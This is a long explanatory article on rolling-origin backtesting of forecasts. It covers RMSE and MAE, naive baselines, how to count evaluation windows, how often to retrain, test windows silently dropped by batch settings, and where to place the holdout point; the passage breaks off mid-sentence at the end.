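# Rolling-origin backtesting of multi-horizon forecasts: measuring accuracy across horizons with RMSE

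## Forecast errors, baselines and RMSE

A rolling-origin backtest uses past data to estimate how accurate a forecasting method is. The tester picks a past date, forecasts several steps ahead using only data up to that date, and compares the forecasts with what actually happened. The tester then does the same from a later date. Testers often summarize the results as one number, the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is easy to overinterpret.

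### Origins, horizons and errors

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as monthly sales or hourly river levels. The value at time t is written y(t). A point forecast is a single number predicted for a future value, while a probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible values with their probabilities. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that forecasts ought to be probabilistic because the future is uncertain, but accepts that decisions, markets and reporting rules often require a single number.

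The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecaster may use. The horizon, h, is how many steps after the origin the forecast value lies, and H is the longest horizon in the test. With monthly data and March as the origin, the forecast for June has horizon 3. (Many papers also use "horizon" for the whole stretch of H steps.)

Write f(t,h) for the forecast from origin t at horizon h. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast:

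e(t,h) = y(t+h) − f(t,h)

If the March forecast for June was 110 and the actual value is 120, the error is 10, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Some forecasters instead subtract the actual value from the forecast. Stephan Kolassa, Bahman Rostami-Tabar and Enno Siemsen do this in their textbook chapter *Error measures* so that an over-forecast has a positive error. Squared and absolute errors are the same under both conventions, but an average error changes sign, so interpreting it requires knowing which convention a report uses.

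### Why a good fit says little

Fitting a model means choosing its parameters so that it reproduces past data closely. A residual is the difference between a past value and the value the fitted model gives for it. In the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos explain that residuals differ from forecast errors in two ways. Residuals come from the same data used to choose the parameters, while forecast errors come from later data. Residuals also concern only one step ahead, while a forecast may extend many steps.

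The main problem with using residuals to measure forecast accuracy is that the same data are used to fit the model and to evaluate it. If the method forecasts the historical average, for example, its fitted value for 1995 is the average of the whole series, including later years that nobody could have used in 1995. The problem is worse with flexible models. A curve with twenty free parameters can pass exactly through twenty points, leaving residuals of zero, and still forecast the twenty-first badly.

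For very simple methods, the gap between the RMSE of the residuals and the RMSE of genuine forecasts can be small. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos apply the drift method, which extends the average past change in a straight line, to the Dow Jones stock index. The RMSE is 22.5 for the residuals and 22.7 for genuine one-step forecasts. The drift method has only one parameter to estimate, which leaves little room for overfitting. A small gap can't be assumed for a neural network with thousands of parameters, and the only way to check is to keep back the later part of the series, the holdout, and score forecasts on it. The Duke University course notes *Simple forecasting models* call this probably the most important diagnostic test of a model.

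### RMSE, MSE and MAE

Given n forecast errors e₁, …, eₙ, three summaries are in common use:

- Mean squared error: MSE = (e₁² + … + eₙ²) / n
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √MSE
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / n

Errors of 1, −1 and 4 have squares of 1, 1 and 16, so the MSE is 6 and the RMSE is about 2.45. The MAE is 2. Taking the root converts the MSE from squared units, such as squared dollars, to the units of the data. It never changes which of two methods ranks higher on the same set of errors.

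RMSE is never smaller than MAE. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a paper on ocean forecasts, shows that the squared RMSE equals the squared MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors. In the example, the squared RMSE is 6, the squared MAE is 4 and the variance is 2. The two measures are equal only when every error has the same size, and the more the sizes vary, the more RMSE exceeds MAE.

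Academics use squared error more often than businesses do. In the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Gneiting counted 32 papers that scored forecasts by an average error. Of these, 21 used squared error and 10 used absolute error. In a 2007 survey of businesses that he cites, 9 percent used squared error and 36 percent used absolute error.

People have debated whether to use RMSE or MAE for some two hundred years. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that this is a false choice because each measure suits a different kind of error. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability of an error e falls off as exp(−e²/2σ²), where σ is the typical size of an error. Multiplying these probabilities adds up the squares in the exponent, so the model with the smallest MSE, and therefore the smallest RMSE, is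 the one that makes the data most probable. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the exponent contains |e| instead, so the same reasoning favours MAE. Real errors rarely fit either distribution exactly, and errors several steps ahead are usually not independent, so this reasoning can only guide the initial choice of measure.

### Bias and variance inside the MSE

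The mean error, with signs kept, measures bias: whether the forecasts run too low or too high on average. MSE contains the bias in a simple way. Write each error as the mean error m plus a deviation d. Its square is m² + 2md + d². The deviations average to zero, so the middle term vanishes when averaged over all the errors, leaving

MSE = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) split MSE this way for business forecasts of American gross national product for 1953–63. One set of forecasts had an RMSE of 16.7 billion dollars and was about 11 billion too low on average, with bias making up roughly two fifths of its MSE. Another set had an RMSE of 7.9 billion, and bias made up only about a twentieth of its MSE. The split matters because a forecaster can correct a steady bias by adding a constant, but this does not reduce the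 scatter of the errors around their average. The correction will improve future forecasts as long as the forecaster's habit and the economy stay the same.

An unbiased forecast can still be less accurate than a biased one. Kolassa and his co-authors imagine demand that alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. A flat forecast of 11 has no bias and an MSE of 1. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is always half a unit too low, but its MSE is only 0.25. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10 and the forecasts don't change, the flat forecast's MSE rises to 9 and the alternating forecast's to 11.25, which reverses the ranking. The alternating forecast still has the lower MAE, at 1.5 against 1.8. Anyone comparing models by RMSE should check for outliers like this one before trusting the ranking, and decide whether errors of that size matter or are an accident.

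### Squared error rewards the mean, absolute error the median

The choice between RMSE and MAE also changes which forecast is best. Suppose past experience points to five equally likely outcomes, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the forecaster must name one number. Expected squared error, and so RMSE, is lowest for a forecast of 2, the mean, while expected absolute error is lowest for a forecast of 0, the median.

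| Forecast | Squared errors | RMSE | Absolute errors | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (mean) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 64 | 4.00 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 3.2 |
| 0 (median) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 4.47 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2.0 |

For the outcomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the constant forecast with the lowest RMSE is 2, a value that never occurs, and the one with the lowest MAE is 0. In general, the mean minimizes RMSE and the median minimizes MAE. For a constant forecast, mean squared error is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared bias. The variance is 16 here and does not depend on the forecast, so the error is lowest when the bias is zero, which happens at the mean. Forecasting 0 adds a squared bias of 4 and raises RMSE from 4 to √20, or about 4.47. For MAE, raising the forecast from 0 to 1 increases four absolute errors by 1 and reduces the fifth by 1, so the total gets worse. MAE is lowest when no more than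 half of the outcomes lie on either side of the forecast, which is true at the median.

The mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal, so the choice between them doesn't matter, but many forecast quantities are skewed. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) draws data from a known log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Its mean is about 4.5 and its median about 2.5, so two forecasters who both know the distribution could give very different forecasts and both be right. Slow-moving retail goods are an extreme case. If a product has no sales on most days, its median is zero, so always forecasting zero gives the lowest MAE but is useless for deciding how much to stock.

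Gneiting simulated forecasts of a volatile daily asset value to show that an unsuitable error measure can favor an uninformed forecaster. One forecaster knows the true variance each day and reports the true mean, while another always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the informed forecaster has a lower MSE (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher MAE (0.97 against 0.96). If the informed forecaster had reported the median, which here is 0.455 times the mean, the MAE would have been 0.86.

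Training on squared error steers a model towards the mean and training on absolute error steers it towards the median, so a model trained on one measure is at a disadvantage when judged by the other. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses a moderately skewed gamma distribution with mean 2 and median 1.678. Its variance is 2, so forecasting the mean gives an RMSE of 1.414. Forecasting the median adds a squared bias of 0.104 to the mean squared error, which raises the RMSE to 1.450. The penalty is about 2.5 percent even for a forecaster who knows the distribution exactly, and published improvements are often no bigger.

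Mismatches of this kind are common. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, describe papers that compare methods on MAE after training only the proposed method on absolute error and all its rivals on squared error. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a paper on carrying language-model training over to time series, has a different mismatch because it computes MSE and RMSE from the predicted median. How much this matters in practice varies. *QuitoBench* (2026), an open forecasting benchmark, ranked its models by both measures in 18 settings and found rank correlations between 0.685 and 0.952, where 1 would mean identical order. The top model was the same under both, but models in the middle of the table moved by up to three places.

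Gneiting, and later *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023), recommend that evaluators announce in advance either the measure they will score with or the target of the forecast (the mean, the median or something else). Evaluators who announce a target should use only measures for which forecasting that target gives the best expected score. For a test that reports RMSE, the target is the mean.

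### Baselines

RMSE is in the units of the data, so it is easy to read but nearly meaningless without knowing the scale of the series. A typical error of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and very poor for one that sells 30. Comparing series of different sizes therefore requires some form of scaling. A large RMSE also doesn't prove that the method is poor, because some series are mostly noise. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, give the limiting case of white noise, a series of uncorrelated random values with an average of zero. The best linear forecast of white noise is a flat zero, even though the series itself fluctuates.

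So an RMSE needs another RMSE beside it, from a simple forecast of the same values. The naive forecast repeats the last known value at every horizon:

f(t,h) = y(t)

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last known season. If a season has m steps (12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern), then

f(t,h) = y(t + h − km)

where k is the smallest whole number that brings the date back to the origin or earlier. Every future February gets the last observed February.

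The choice of baseline can decide how good a model looks. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos forecast Australian quarterly beer production from the end of 2007 and score the forecasts on the following years. The naive forecast has an RMSE of 62.7 megalitres, the historical average 38.5, and the seasonal naive, which repeats the last observed value for the same quarter, 14.3. A model with an RMSE of 30 would have about half the error of the naive forecast but twice that of the seasonal naive. On the Dow Jones index, the naive forecast beats the historical average, with an RMSE of 62.0 against 148.2 over 42 trading days. Hewamalage and colleagues complain that papers at leading machine-learning conferences, including some prize winners, test long-range forecasts of seasonal series only against non-seasonal baselines.

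For one kind of series the naive forecast is the best anyone can do. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random shock that averages zero and that nothing in the past helps to predict:

y(t+1) = y(t) + ε(t+1)

In a random walk, each value equals the previous value plus a shock, so the value h steps ahead is y(t) plus h future shocks. At the origin, each of these shocks has an expected value of zero, so the mean of y(t+h), given all that is known, is y(t). This is the naive forecast, and it minimizes expected squared error because the mean always does. If each shock has variance σ², the expected MSE is hσ², which grows with the horizon even though no other forecast has a lower expected MSE. A forecast that differs from y(t) by c has an expected MSE of hσ² + c². By the same argument, the seasonal naive forecast is best when each value equals the value a season earlier plus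 a shock.

Hewamalage and colleagues compared forecasts on a simulated random walk. The naive forecast had an RMSE of 0.96, a neural network 0.98, a support vector machine 1.00 and a random forest 1.01. On a plot, the machine-learning forecasts looked respectable because they followed the series closely, one step late, much as the naive forecast does. Exchange rates and share prices come close to random walks, and in a survey of exchange-rate forecasting that Hewamalage and colleagues cite, the random walk was the hardest benchmark to beat. Ordinary business data are less like a random walk, but the naive forecast is still hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter by Kolassa and his co-authors, cites a study across several businesses in which half of the forecasts did no better than repeating the last value.

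## How the forecast origin is rolled forward

The simplest test is a fixed-origin evaluation, in which the forecaster holds back the last H values of a series, forecasts all of them from the date just before, and scores the result. The M4 and M5 competitions, two large public contests organized by Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues, used this design. Entrants to M4 in 2018 forecast 100,000 series, each from one origin. Entrants to M5 in 2020 forecast the daily sales of 30,490 product and store combinations at Walmart over a single 28-day period. Using one origin is practical for a contest because adding another would require the organizers to release the answers to the first round and collect new forecasts.

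A fixed origin gives one error per series at each horizon. A company with a single monthly sales series would judge its six-month-ahead forecasts on one error, which would depend on the chosen origin. The *out of sample testing* documentation for Forecast Pro, a commercial forecasting program, calls the result a "snapshot" and warns that an origin just before or after a dramatic event may change it completely. Thousands of series provide more errors but don't fully solve the problem of timing. The M5 series all end on the same day, so a holiday or a storm in the 28-day test period affects many of them at once.

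Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, made the standard case for using many origins. Each new origin adds an error at every horizon, so one series can supply enough errors to measure accuracy at each horizon separately. The errors also come from different dates, so the results depend less on what happened around any one of them. Tashman was also concerned that published accuracy studies were hard to repeat or compare, because researchers had debated which series and error measures to use but had not formally analyzed how to run the test itself.

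Rolling the forecast origin forward dates back at least to Armstrong and Grohman (1972). In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, they compared three ways of forecasting American air travel from 1963 to 1968. Starting from 1962, they forecast every year up to 1968, then added the actual figure for 1963 and forecast 1964 to 1968. They continued this way until they had added the 1967 figure and forecast 1968. This gave 21 forecasts per method, six of them one year ahead but only one six years ahead. The average percentage error was 5.8 for an econometric model, 19.3 for a simple extrapolation of past growth and 28.1 for the judgment of the Federal Aviation Administration's experts.

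Hewamalage and colleagues list "time series cross-validation" and "prequential evaluation" as synonyms for rolling-origin evaluation, and many practitioners, especially in finance, call it "walk-forward validation". Unlike ordinary cross-validation, which splits the data into random parts and tests on each in turn, a rolling-origin test always uses training data that come before the values being forecast.

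### The procedure and a worked example

1. Choose the longest horizon H, the first origin t₀ and the step s, which is how far the origin moves each time.
2. Give the forecasting method the data up to and including the origin, and nothing later.
3. Forecast the next H values.
4. Subtract each forecast from the actual value, and store the error together with its origin and its horizon.
5. Move the origin forward by s and repeat from step 2, until fewer than H values remain after the origin.

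One origin, its H forecasts and the values that score them make up an evaluation window. Take a series of nine values:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 17 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 22 | 24 | 30 |

Let the longest horizon H be 3, the first origin 4 and the step 1. From origin 4, the naive method forecasts 20 for times 5, 6 and 7. The actual values are 21, 23 and 22, so the errors are 1, 3 and 2. Origins 5 and 6 work the same way.

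| Origin | Forecast at every horizon | Error at h = 1 | Error at h = 2 | Error at h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 23 | −1 | 1 | 7 |

The table has one row of errors per evaluation window and one column per horizon. A tester can average the errors by window, by horizon, or over the whole table, and the results generally differ. The largest error, 7, comes from the jump to 30 at the end of the series, which the naive forecast could not predict.

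The nine errors in the table come from forecasts of only five values. The seventh value is scored three times, from origin 4 at horizon 3, origin 5 at horizon 2 and origin 6 at horizon 1. The sixth and eighth values are each scored twice, and the fifth and ninth once. The influence of an unusual value therefore depends on where it falls. The jump to 30 is scored once because it comes last, but it would have been scored three times at time 7. This matters less in a long holdout. With a 364-day holdout, a 28-day horizon and a one-day step, every day except the first 27 and the last 27 is scored 28 times. Errors from overlapping windows are also not independent, which complicates any test of whether two models differ.

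The example also shows how a fixed origin can mislead. A forecaster who held back the last three values would use origin 6 alone. Suppose a second method always adds 4.5 to the last known value, which is far too much for most of this series. From origin 6 it forecasts 27.5, and its squared errors total 48.75, against 51 for the naive forecast. From origins 4 and 5 its squared errors total 20.75 each time, against 14 for the naive forecast. The second method has the smaller error from origin 6 only because the series jumped in the last period.

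Software that runs such tests has to record each forecast's origin as well as its date. Time 7 in the example has three different forecasts, so the date alone does not distinguish them. *The Nixtlaverse* (Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Python forecasting libraries that label every forecast from a rolling-origin test with its series, the date it is for and its origin. Because all the libraries share this format, the developers could run statistical, machine-learning and neural models, and a program from outside the family, through a single rolling-origin test on the M5 data.

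Hyndman's *Time series cross-validation* documents a similar tool for the statistical language R. His function returns a grid of errors with one row per origin and one column per horizon, like the table above. By default, it starts at the first observation, so the earliest errors come from models fitted to only a handful of values, if the method can produce a forecast from so few. Averaging the whole grid includes these errors unless the user sets an option to skip an initial period.

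### Counting the windows

For T observations, a first origin t₀, a longest horizon H and a step s, the number of complete windows is

floor((T − H − t₀) / s) + 1

where floor means rounding down to a whole number. The last origin that still has H values after it is T − H. The distance from t₀ to that point is T − H − t₀, and dividing by s gives the number of moves that fit. The 1 counts the window at t₀ itself. In the worked example this is (9 − 3 − 4)/1 + 1 = 3.

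The documentation for the R package greybox has a larger example, with 25 observations, a first origin of 15, a horizon of 3 and a step of 1. The formula gives (25 − 3 − 15)/1 + 1 = 8, which matches the eight windows shown there, with origins 15 to 22.

A larger step means fewer windows and less computing. With a step of 3 in the greybox example, 7/3 rounds down to 2, so two steps fit after the first origin, giving three windows from origins 15, 18 and 21. They don't overlap, but they cover only times 16 to 24, so the newest observation is never scored. Starting at origin 16 also gives three windows, and the last one ends at time 25. Counting origins backwards from the end of the series is therefore safer when the step is larger than 1, because any leftover observations then fall at the start.

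The step between origins can also mix the effect of the horizon with that of the day of the week. If the data are daily, the step is 7 and the first origin is a Sunday, then every origin is a Sunday, horizon 1 is always a Monday and horizon 6 is always a Saturday. If a shop is hard to forecast on Saturdays, the model would then appear to do badly six days ahead. This does no harm if the business issues its forecasts every Sunday. If it issues them daily, a step of 1 avoids the problem, as does any step that is not a multiple of 7, given enough windows.

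The procedure above stops when fewer than H values remain after the origin. A tester with a short series may prefer to continue with incomplete windows, as Armstrong and Grohman did. In the greybox documentation, this version runs from origin 17 to origin 24. From origin 23, the tester can forecast only two steps ahead, and from origin 24 only one. This gives eight errors at horizon 1, seven at horizon 2 and six at horizon 3, whereas complete windows from the same starting point would give six at each horizon.

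Continuing to the end of the nine-value series would add origin 7, with errors 2 and 8, and origin 8, with error 6. The final jump would then count three times instead of once. The extra errors add information about recent performance, which is useful when data are scarce. But short horizons supply more of the errors than long ones, so an average over all of them gives more weight to the easier forecasts. The greybox documentation also warns against comparing results from the complete and incomplete versions directly, because they come from different origins.

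### Expanding and rolling training windows

At each origin, the tester must choose how much past data to train the model on. An expanding training window includes all observations up to the origin. A rolling training window includes only a fixed number of the most recent observations, so each time the origin moves forward, the window adds new observations and drops the same number of the oldest ones. In the worked example, an expanding window covers times 1 to 4, then 1 to 5, then 1 to 6, while a rolling window of length 4 covers 1 to 4, then 2 to 5, then 3 to 6. Either window can be used with a rolling origin, though the shared word "rolling" causes some confusion.

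Choosing the length of the training window means balancing precision against relevance. Suppose a series fluctuates independently around a constant level with variance σ², and the method forecasts the average of the last n observations. The expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/n), where σ² is the noise in the future value and σ²/n comes from estimating the level on limited data. If 100 past observations are available, using all of them gives an expected squared error of 1.01σ², while using only the last 10 gives 1.10σ², which is about 9 percent higher.

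Now suppose the level was 10 for the first 90 observations and 20 for the last 10. The average of all 100 is 11, which is 9 below the current level and adds 81 to the expected squared error. The average of the last 10 is 20, which matches the current level. The sensible length of a rolling window therefore depends on how often the series shifts like this, which nobody knows in advance.

Armstrong and Grohman used a rolling window for their extrapolation. From a 1962 origin they projected the growth rate of 1952 to 1962, and from a 1963 origin they projected that of 1953 to 1963. Most recent studies use expanding windows, partly because companies rarely throw data away and partly because many series are too short to lose any. Later windows then have more training data than earlier ones, so if accuracy improves over the course of the test, the cause may be easier conditions or a longer history.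 A rolling window removes the second explanation by keeping the history the same length.

### Refitting and updating

When the origin moves, new observations become available, and a model can use them in two ways. Refitting re-estimates its parameters. Updating keeps the parameters and only feeds in the new data. Simple exponential smoothing shows the difference. It keeps a running level, and each new observation moves the level part of the way toward itself:

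new level = α × new observation + (1 − α) × old level

The forecast at every horizon is the current level. With α = 0.5 and a starting level equal to the first value, 17, the level at origin 4 of the example series is 19. When the fifth value, 21, arrives, updating moves the level to 20 and keeps α at 0.5. Refitting chooses α again using all five values and recomputes the level. If the tester does neither, the forecast labelled "from origin 5" is still 19, the forecast made at origin 4, and its actual horizon is one step longer than its label. Some backtests do this by accident, and they understate how accurate the model would be in use.

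The naive forecast has no parameters to refit, so moving the origin only updates the data it uses. Refitting a large neural network, however, may take hours. With a step of one day and a year of origins, refitting at every origin means hundreds of training runs for each model. The compute time of a rolling-origin test therefore depends largely on how often the models are refitted.

Tashman recommended re-estimating the coefficients as the origin moves. Armstrong and Grohman had not done this for their econometric model because they thought it would probably bring only minor improvements.

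Zanotti has done the most extensive recent work on the question. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten global models, meaning models that learn from all the series in a dataset together. The ten ranged from linear regression and gradient-boosted trees to neural networks. One dataset was M5, cut to the 28,298 series with at least 730 days of history. The other was VN1, from a 2024 competition, with weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. The test used an expanding window and a step of 1 throughout:

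| | M5 (daily) | VN1 (weekly) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon | 28 days | 13 weeks |
| Holdout | 364 days | 52 weeks |
| Complete windows, by the formula | 337 | 40 |
| Most frequent retraining | every 7 days | every week |
| Least frequent retraining | never | never |

For M5 this gives about 267 million forecast errors for each combination of model and retraining schedule. Zanotti scored the forecasts with a scaled RMSE, which divides the squared error by that of a naive forecast on the training data.

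Retraining less often did little harm to accuracy. On M5, accuracy barely changed for any model except CatBoost, a tree-based method, and on VN1 it often improved. Where accuracy fell, it fell by less than 5 percent, even for models trained once and used for a whole year. On M5, the retraining schedules did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75 percent, roughly as expected, since it replaces 52 training runs a year with 12 or 13. Training only once cut computing time by about 90 percent. For neural networks on M5, the savings leveled off at around 50 percent.

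Probabilistic forecasts were more sensitive to the retraining interval. On M5 they got steadily worse as the interval grew, though by no more than 5 or 6 percent. Zanotti also found that the best interval for each series was typically three to four weeks on M5 and eight to ten weeks on VN1 for point forecasts, and about two weeks on M5 and four on VN1 for probabilistic forecasts. These intervals are less reliable than the main result because Zanotti chose them after seeing the scores, so some of their advantage is luck that would not carry over to another year.

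Two follow-up studies found similar results for global models. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, averaged the forecasts of several models on the same two datasets. Without retraining, the combinations built from the fastest models lost less than 2 percent in accuracy on M5 and less than 3 percent on VN1. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, added 2,557 daily M4 series from finance, industry and other fields. The loss without retraining again stayed below 5 percent, and the forecasts for a given date changed less from one origin to the next than with retraining.

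That study also found an exception on M5, where exponential smoothing models fitted to each series separately became steadily less accurate the longer they went without retraining. Such a model learns from only one series, while a global model learns patterns shared across thousands. Tashman's advice concerned tests on individual series, so it may apply to single-series models rather than global ones.

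"Retraining" can mean re-estimating the parameters of the existing model or searching again for the best type of model, for example one with or without a trend. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, separates the two and summarizes earlier work by Spiliotis and Petropoulos, who did the same for exponential smoothing on the M4 monthly and M5 daily data. They found that searching for a new model type less often than at every review kept accuracy about the same, or improved it, and saved a lot of computing time.

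Katz then ran all 47,982 eligible monthly M4 series with twelve candidate models. Repeating the search on a fixed schedule took less compute and matched the accuracy of a full search at every review, because changing the model type made little average difference on these series. More elaborate triggers, which repeat the search only when recent errors look bad, added little. Their clearest gain over a fixed schedule was 0.4 percent, at a horizon of 18 months. With so many series, that difference is statistically very clear (t = −9.0) but too small to matter to most users.

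All of this evidence comes from fairly stable series, which Zanotti gives as the likely reason the models stayed accurate for so long. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of forecasting the computing capacity that IT systems will need, compared monthly retraining with retraining only when a detector signalled a change in the data. The results were mixed. In one case the detector led to fewer retraining runs and better accuracy, but for another series monthly retraining was substantially more accurate in most settings.

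A rolling-origin test measures a model together with its retraining schedule. If a company plans to retrain every quarter, refitting at every origin will make the model look somewhat better or worse than it will be in use, and the difference will probably be larger if the model forecasts each series separately. The backtest should follow the planned schedule, and its report should state that schedule. If no schedule has been set, Zanotti's results suggest that for a global model on stable retail data, refitting about once a month is unlikely to distort the scores much.

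### Choosing the number of windows

More windows give more reliable results, but the cost grows with the number of series times the number of windows. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks aimed mainly at pretrained models, set the number by the size of the dataset:

| Series in the dataset | Evaluation windows |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | up to 20 |
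| 10 to 2,000 | up to 10 |
| More than 2,000 | 1 |

They also require at least 2H + 1 past observations before the first window, which is 61 days for a 30-day horizon. The rule for the number of windows balances computation against statistical reliability. A dataset with five series needs many windows because each window gives only five errors per horizon, compared with 5,000 for a dataset with 5,000 series.

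The rule controls the number of errors well but does little to reduce the dependence on a single origin. A dataset with 2,000 series can have 20,000 combinations of series and window, while one with 2,001 series has 2,001, all from one origin. For the largest datasets, the benchmark therefore uses the same fixed-origin design as M4 and M5. Shchur and colleagues average the errors over windows within each task and weight all tasks equally, so a task scored from one origin counts as much toward a model's ranking as a task scored from twenty. This is a defensible compromise when some models are slow and there are 100 tasks to run. A company choosing a model for its own 5,000 products has only one task and can usually test from more than one origin.

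### Windows that evaluation code drops

A test can also lose windows through a programming error. Neural network code processes windows in batches, for example 32 at a time, and the total number of windows rarely divides evenly by the batch size. Much published code for long-range forecasting sets `drop_last=True`, which discards the final, incomplete batch. This is harmless in training, but in testing it removes those windows from the score without warning.

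*XCTFormer* (2026), a paper on a neural forecasting model, explains that researchers discarded the last incomplete batch to keep all batches the same size. If a program computes the average error of each batch and then averages the results, a final batch of 17 windows counts as much as a full batch of 32. Discarding the last batch avoids that distortion but loses data. The better solution is to keep every window and weight each batch's average error by the number of windows in the batch.

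The size of the loss depends on the batch size, as the ETTh1 dataset shows. ETTh1 records the oil temperature and load of an electricity transformer every hour, and it is one of the most common test sets for long-range forecasting. The usual holdout is four months of 30 days, or 2,880 hours. With a horizon of 720 hours and a step of 1, the formula gives 2,880 − 720 + 1 = 2,161 windows. This agrees with the count in *Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2024), whose researchers set their batch size to exactly 2,161 so that they would score as many windows as the earlier work they compared against. Smaller batches lose some:

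| Batch size | Windows scored | Windows lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,161 | 0 |
| 32 | 2,144 | 17 (0.8%) |
| 64 | 2,112 | 49 (2.3%) |
| 128 | 2,048 | 113 (5.2%) |

Test code normally reads windows in date order, so the dropped windows are the most recent. With a batch size of 128, the last 113 hours of the holdout are never scored. In the nine-value example, a batch size of 2 would keep origins 4 and 5 and discard origin 6, which has the only large error in the table. Two researchers who test the same model with different batch sizes get different scores. A comparison between two models can also depend on how much memory each needs, because memory limits the batch size.

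The gaps between models on ETTh1 are small enough for this to matter. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) quotes a published comparison in which the three best models had mean squared errors of 0.403, 0.404 and 0.406.

Ait Yahia and his co-authors traced the fault to the code of Informer, a forecasting model that many later projects built on. In September 2026 they checked the official code of sixteen models and found that nine no longer drop any test windows. RTSF, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch still do by default. S-Mamba also has the setting that drops windows switched on, but it tests one window at a time and so drops none. RTSF predates the first reports of the fault. xPatch's developers kept the setting on purpose, to match the published scores of older models, and point users to separate results without it.

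Several papers now report their results both before and after the fix. Only the corrected results are comparable across papers, and Ait Yahia and colleagues advise against comparing them with scores from the six affected programs. A reader who has the code can use the window formula to check for missing windows. If a test on ETTh1 at a horizon of 720 hours with the usual holdout scores fewer than 2,161 windows, some were left out.

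## Where to place the holdout point

The forecaster has to choose the first origin used in the window formula. This date, where the holdout begins, is the holdout point. An earlier holdout point gives more errors to average but leaves less data for the first fits. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, describe this trade-off and call the literature "largely silent" on the best way to split a sample.

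How much each side of the trade-off matters depends on the model. Suppose a tester has 120 months of data that fluctuate independently, with variance σ², around a fixed average for each calendar month. The method forecasts each month with the average of the same month in the n earlier years, so its expected squared error is again σ²(1 + 1/n). If the holdout point comes after 60 months, the first fit uses five years of data and its forecasts have an expected squared error of 1.20σ². If it comes after 96 months, the first fit uses eight years and the expected squared error is 1.125σ², which makes the RMSE about 3 percent lower.

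But the later holdout point leaves 24 one-step errors instead of 60. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an RMSE computed from N of them typically differs from its long-run value by a fraction of about 1/√(2N), which is 9 percent for 60 errors and 14 percent for 24. Here the early holdout point is probably the better choice, since it makes the forecasts only 3 percent less accurate at the first origin and affects later ones less. It would not suit a neural network with thousands of parameters, because a first fit on 60 values would be close to useless.

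An early holdout point also tends to make the measured RMSE too high, because some of the models scored in the backtest are fitted on only half of the 120 months that the deployed model will use. This most affects models that need a lot of data, so a comparison with a very early holdout point favors simple ones.

### Rules of thumb

The precision of an RMSE depends on the number of errors, not on their share of the series. Many practitioners hold back about 20 percent of the series, which is easy to apply and leaves most of the data for fitting. But 20 percent of four years of monthly data is less than ten months, too short to score a single twelve-month forecast. Twenty percent of ten years of hourly data is about 17,500 hours, far more than necessary to score next-day forecasts.

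A second common rule is to hold back at least as many values as the longest horizon, H. With fewer, the tester cannot score that horizon. But a holdout of exactly H values has only one complete window, so the test has all the problems of a fixed-origin design. If the origin moves forward one period at a time, getting k errors at horizon H takes H + k − 1 values. For example, getting 40 errors at twelve months ahead takes 51 months of holdout data.

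For seasonal data, the usual advice is to hold back at least one full seasonal cycle. A toy seller who holds back only January to June never scores a forecast for December, when much of the year's sales may occur. One cycle still contains only one December, which may have been unusual. It also ties each month to one horizon. With monthly data, H = 12 and a 12-month holdout that starts in January, the only complete window has January at horizon 1 and December at horizon 12. To score every calendar month once at every horizon, the tester needs twelve origins, and so a holdout of 12 + 12 − 1 = 23 months. Before the holdout point, the seasonal naive forecast needs one full cycle of data, and a method that estimates how much Decembers vary needs at least two.

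Economists often fix a number of years instead. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) cites studies that fit models on the first 20 years of data and score the rest, and others that reserve the last 10 or 20 years for scoring. It calls all these choices ad hoc. A holdout chosen by any of these rules can still have too few forecast errors to tell two models apart.

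### How many errors a comparison needs

If one model's MSE on the holdout is 20 percent below another's, its RMSE is about 11 percent lower, since the square root of 0.8 is about 0.894. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, calculated how long the holdout has to be before a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

He did this by simulating forecast errors directly, without any forecasts. The errors of two models, x and y, follow

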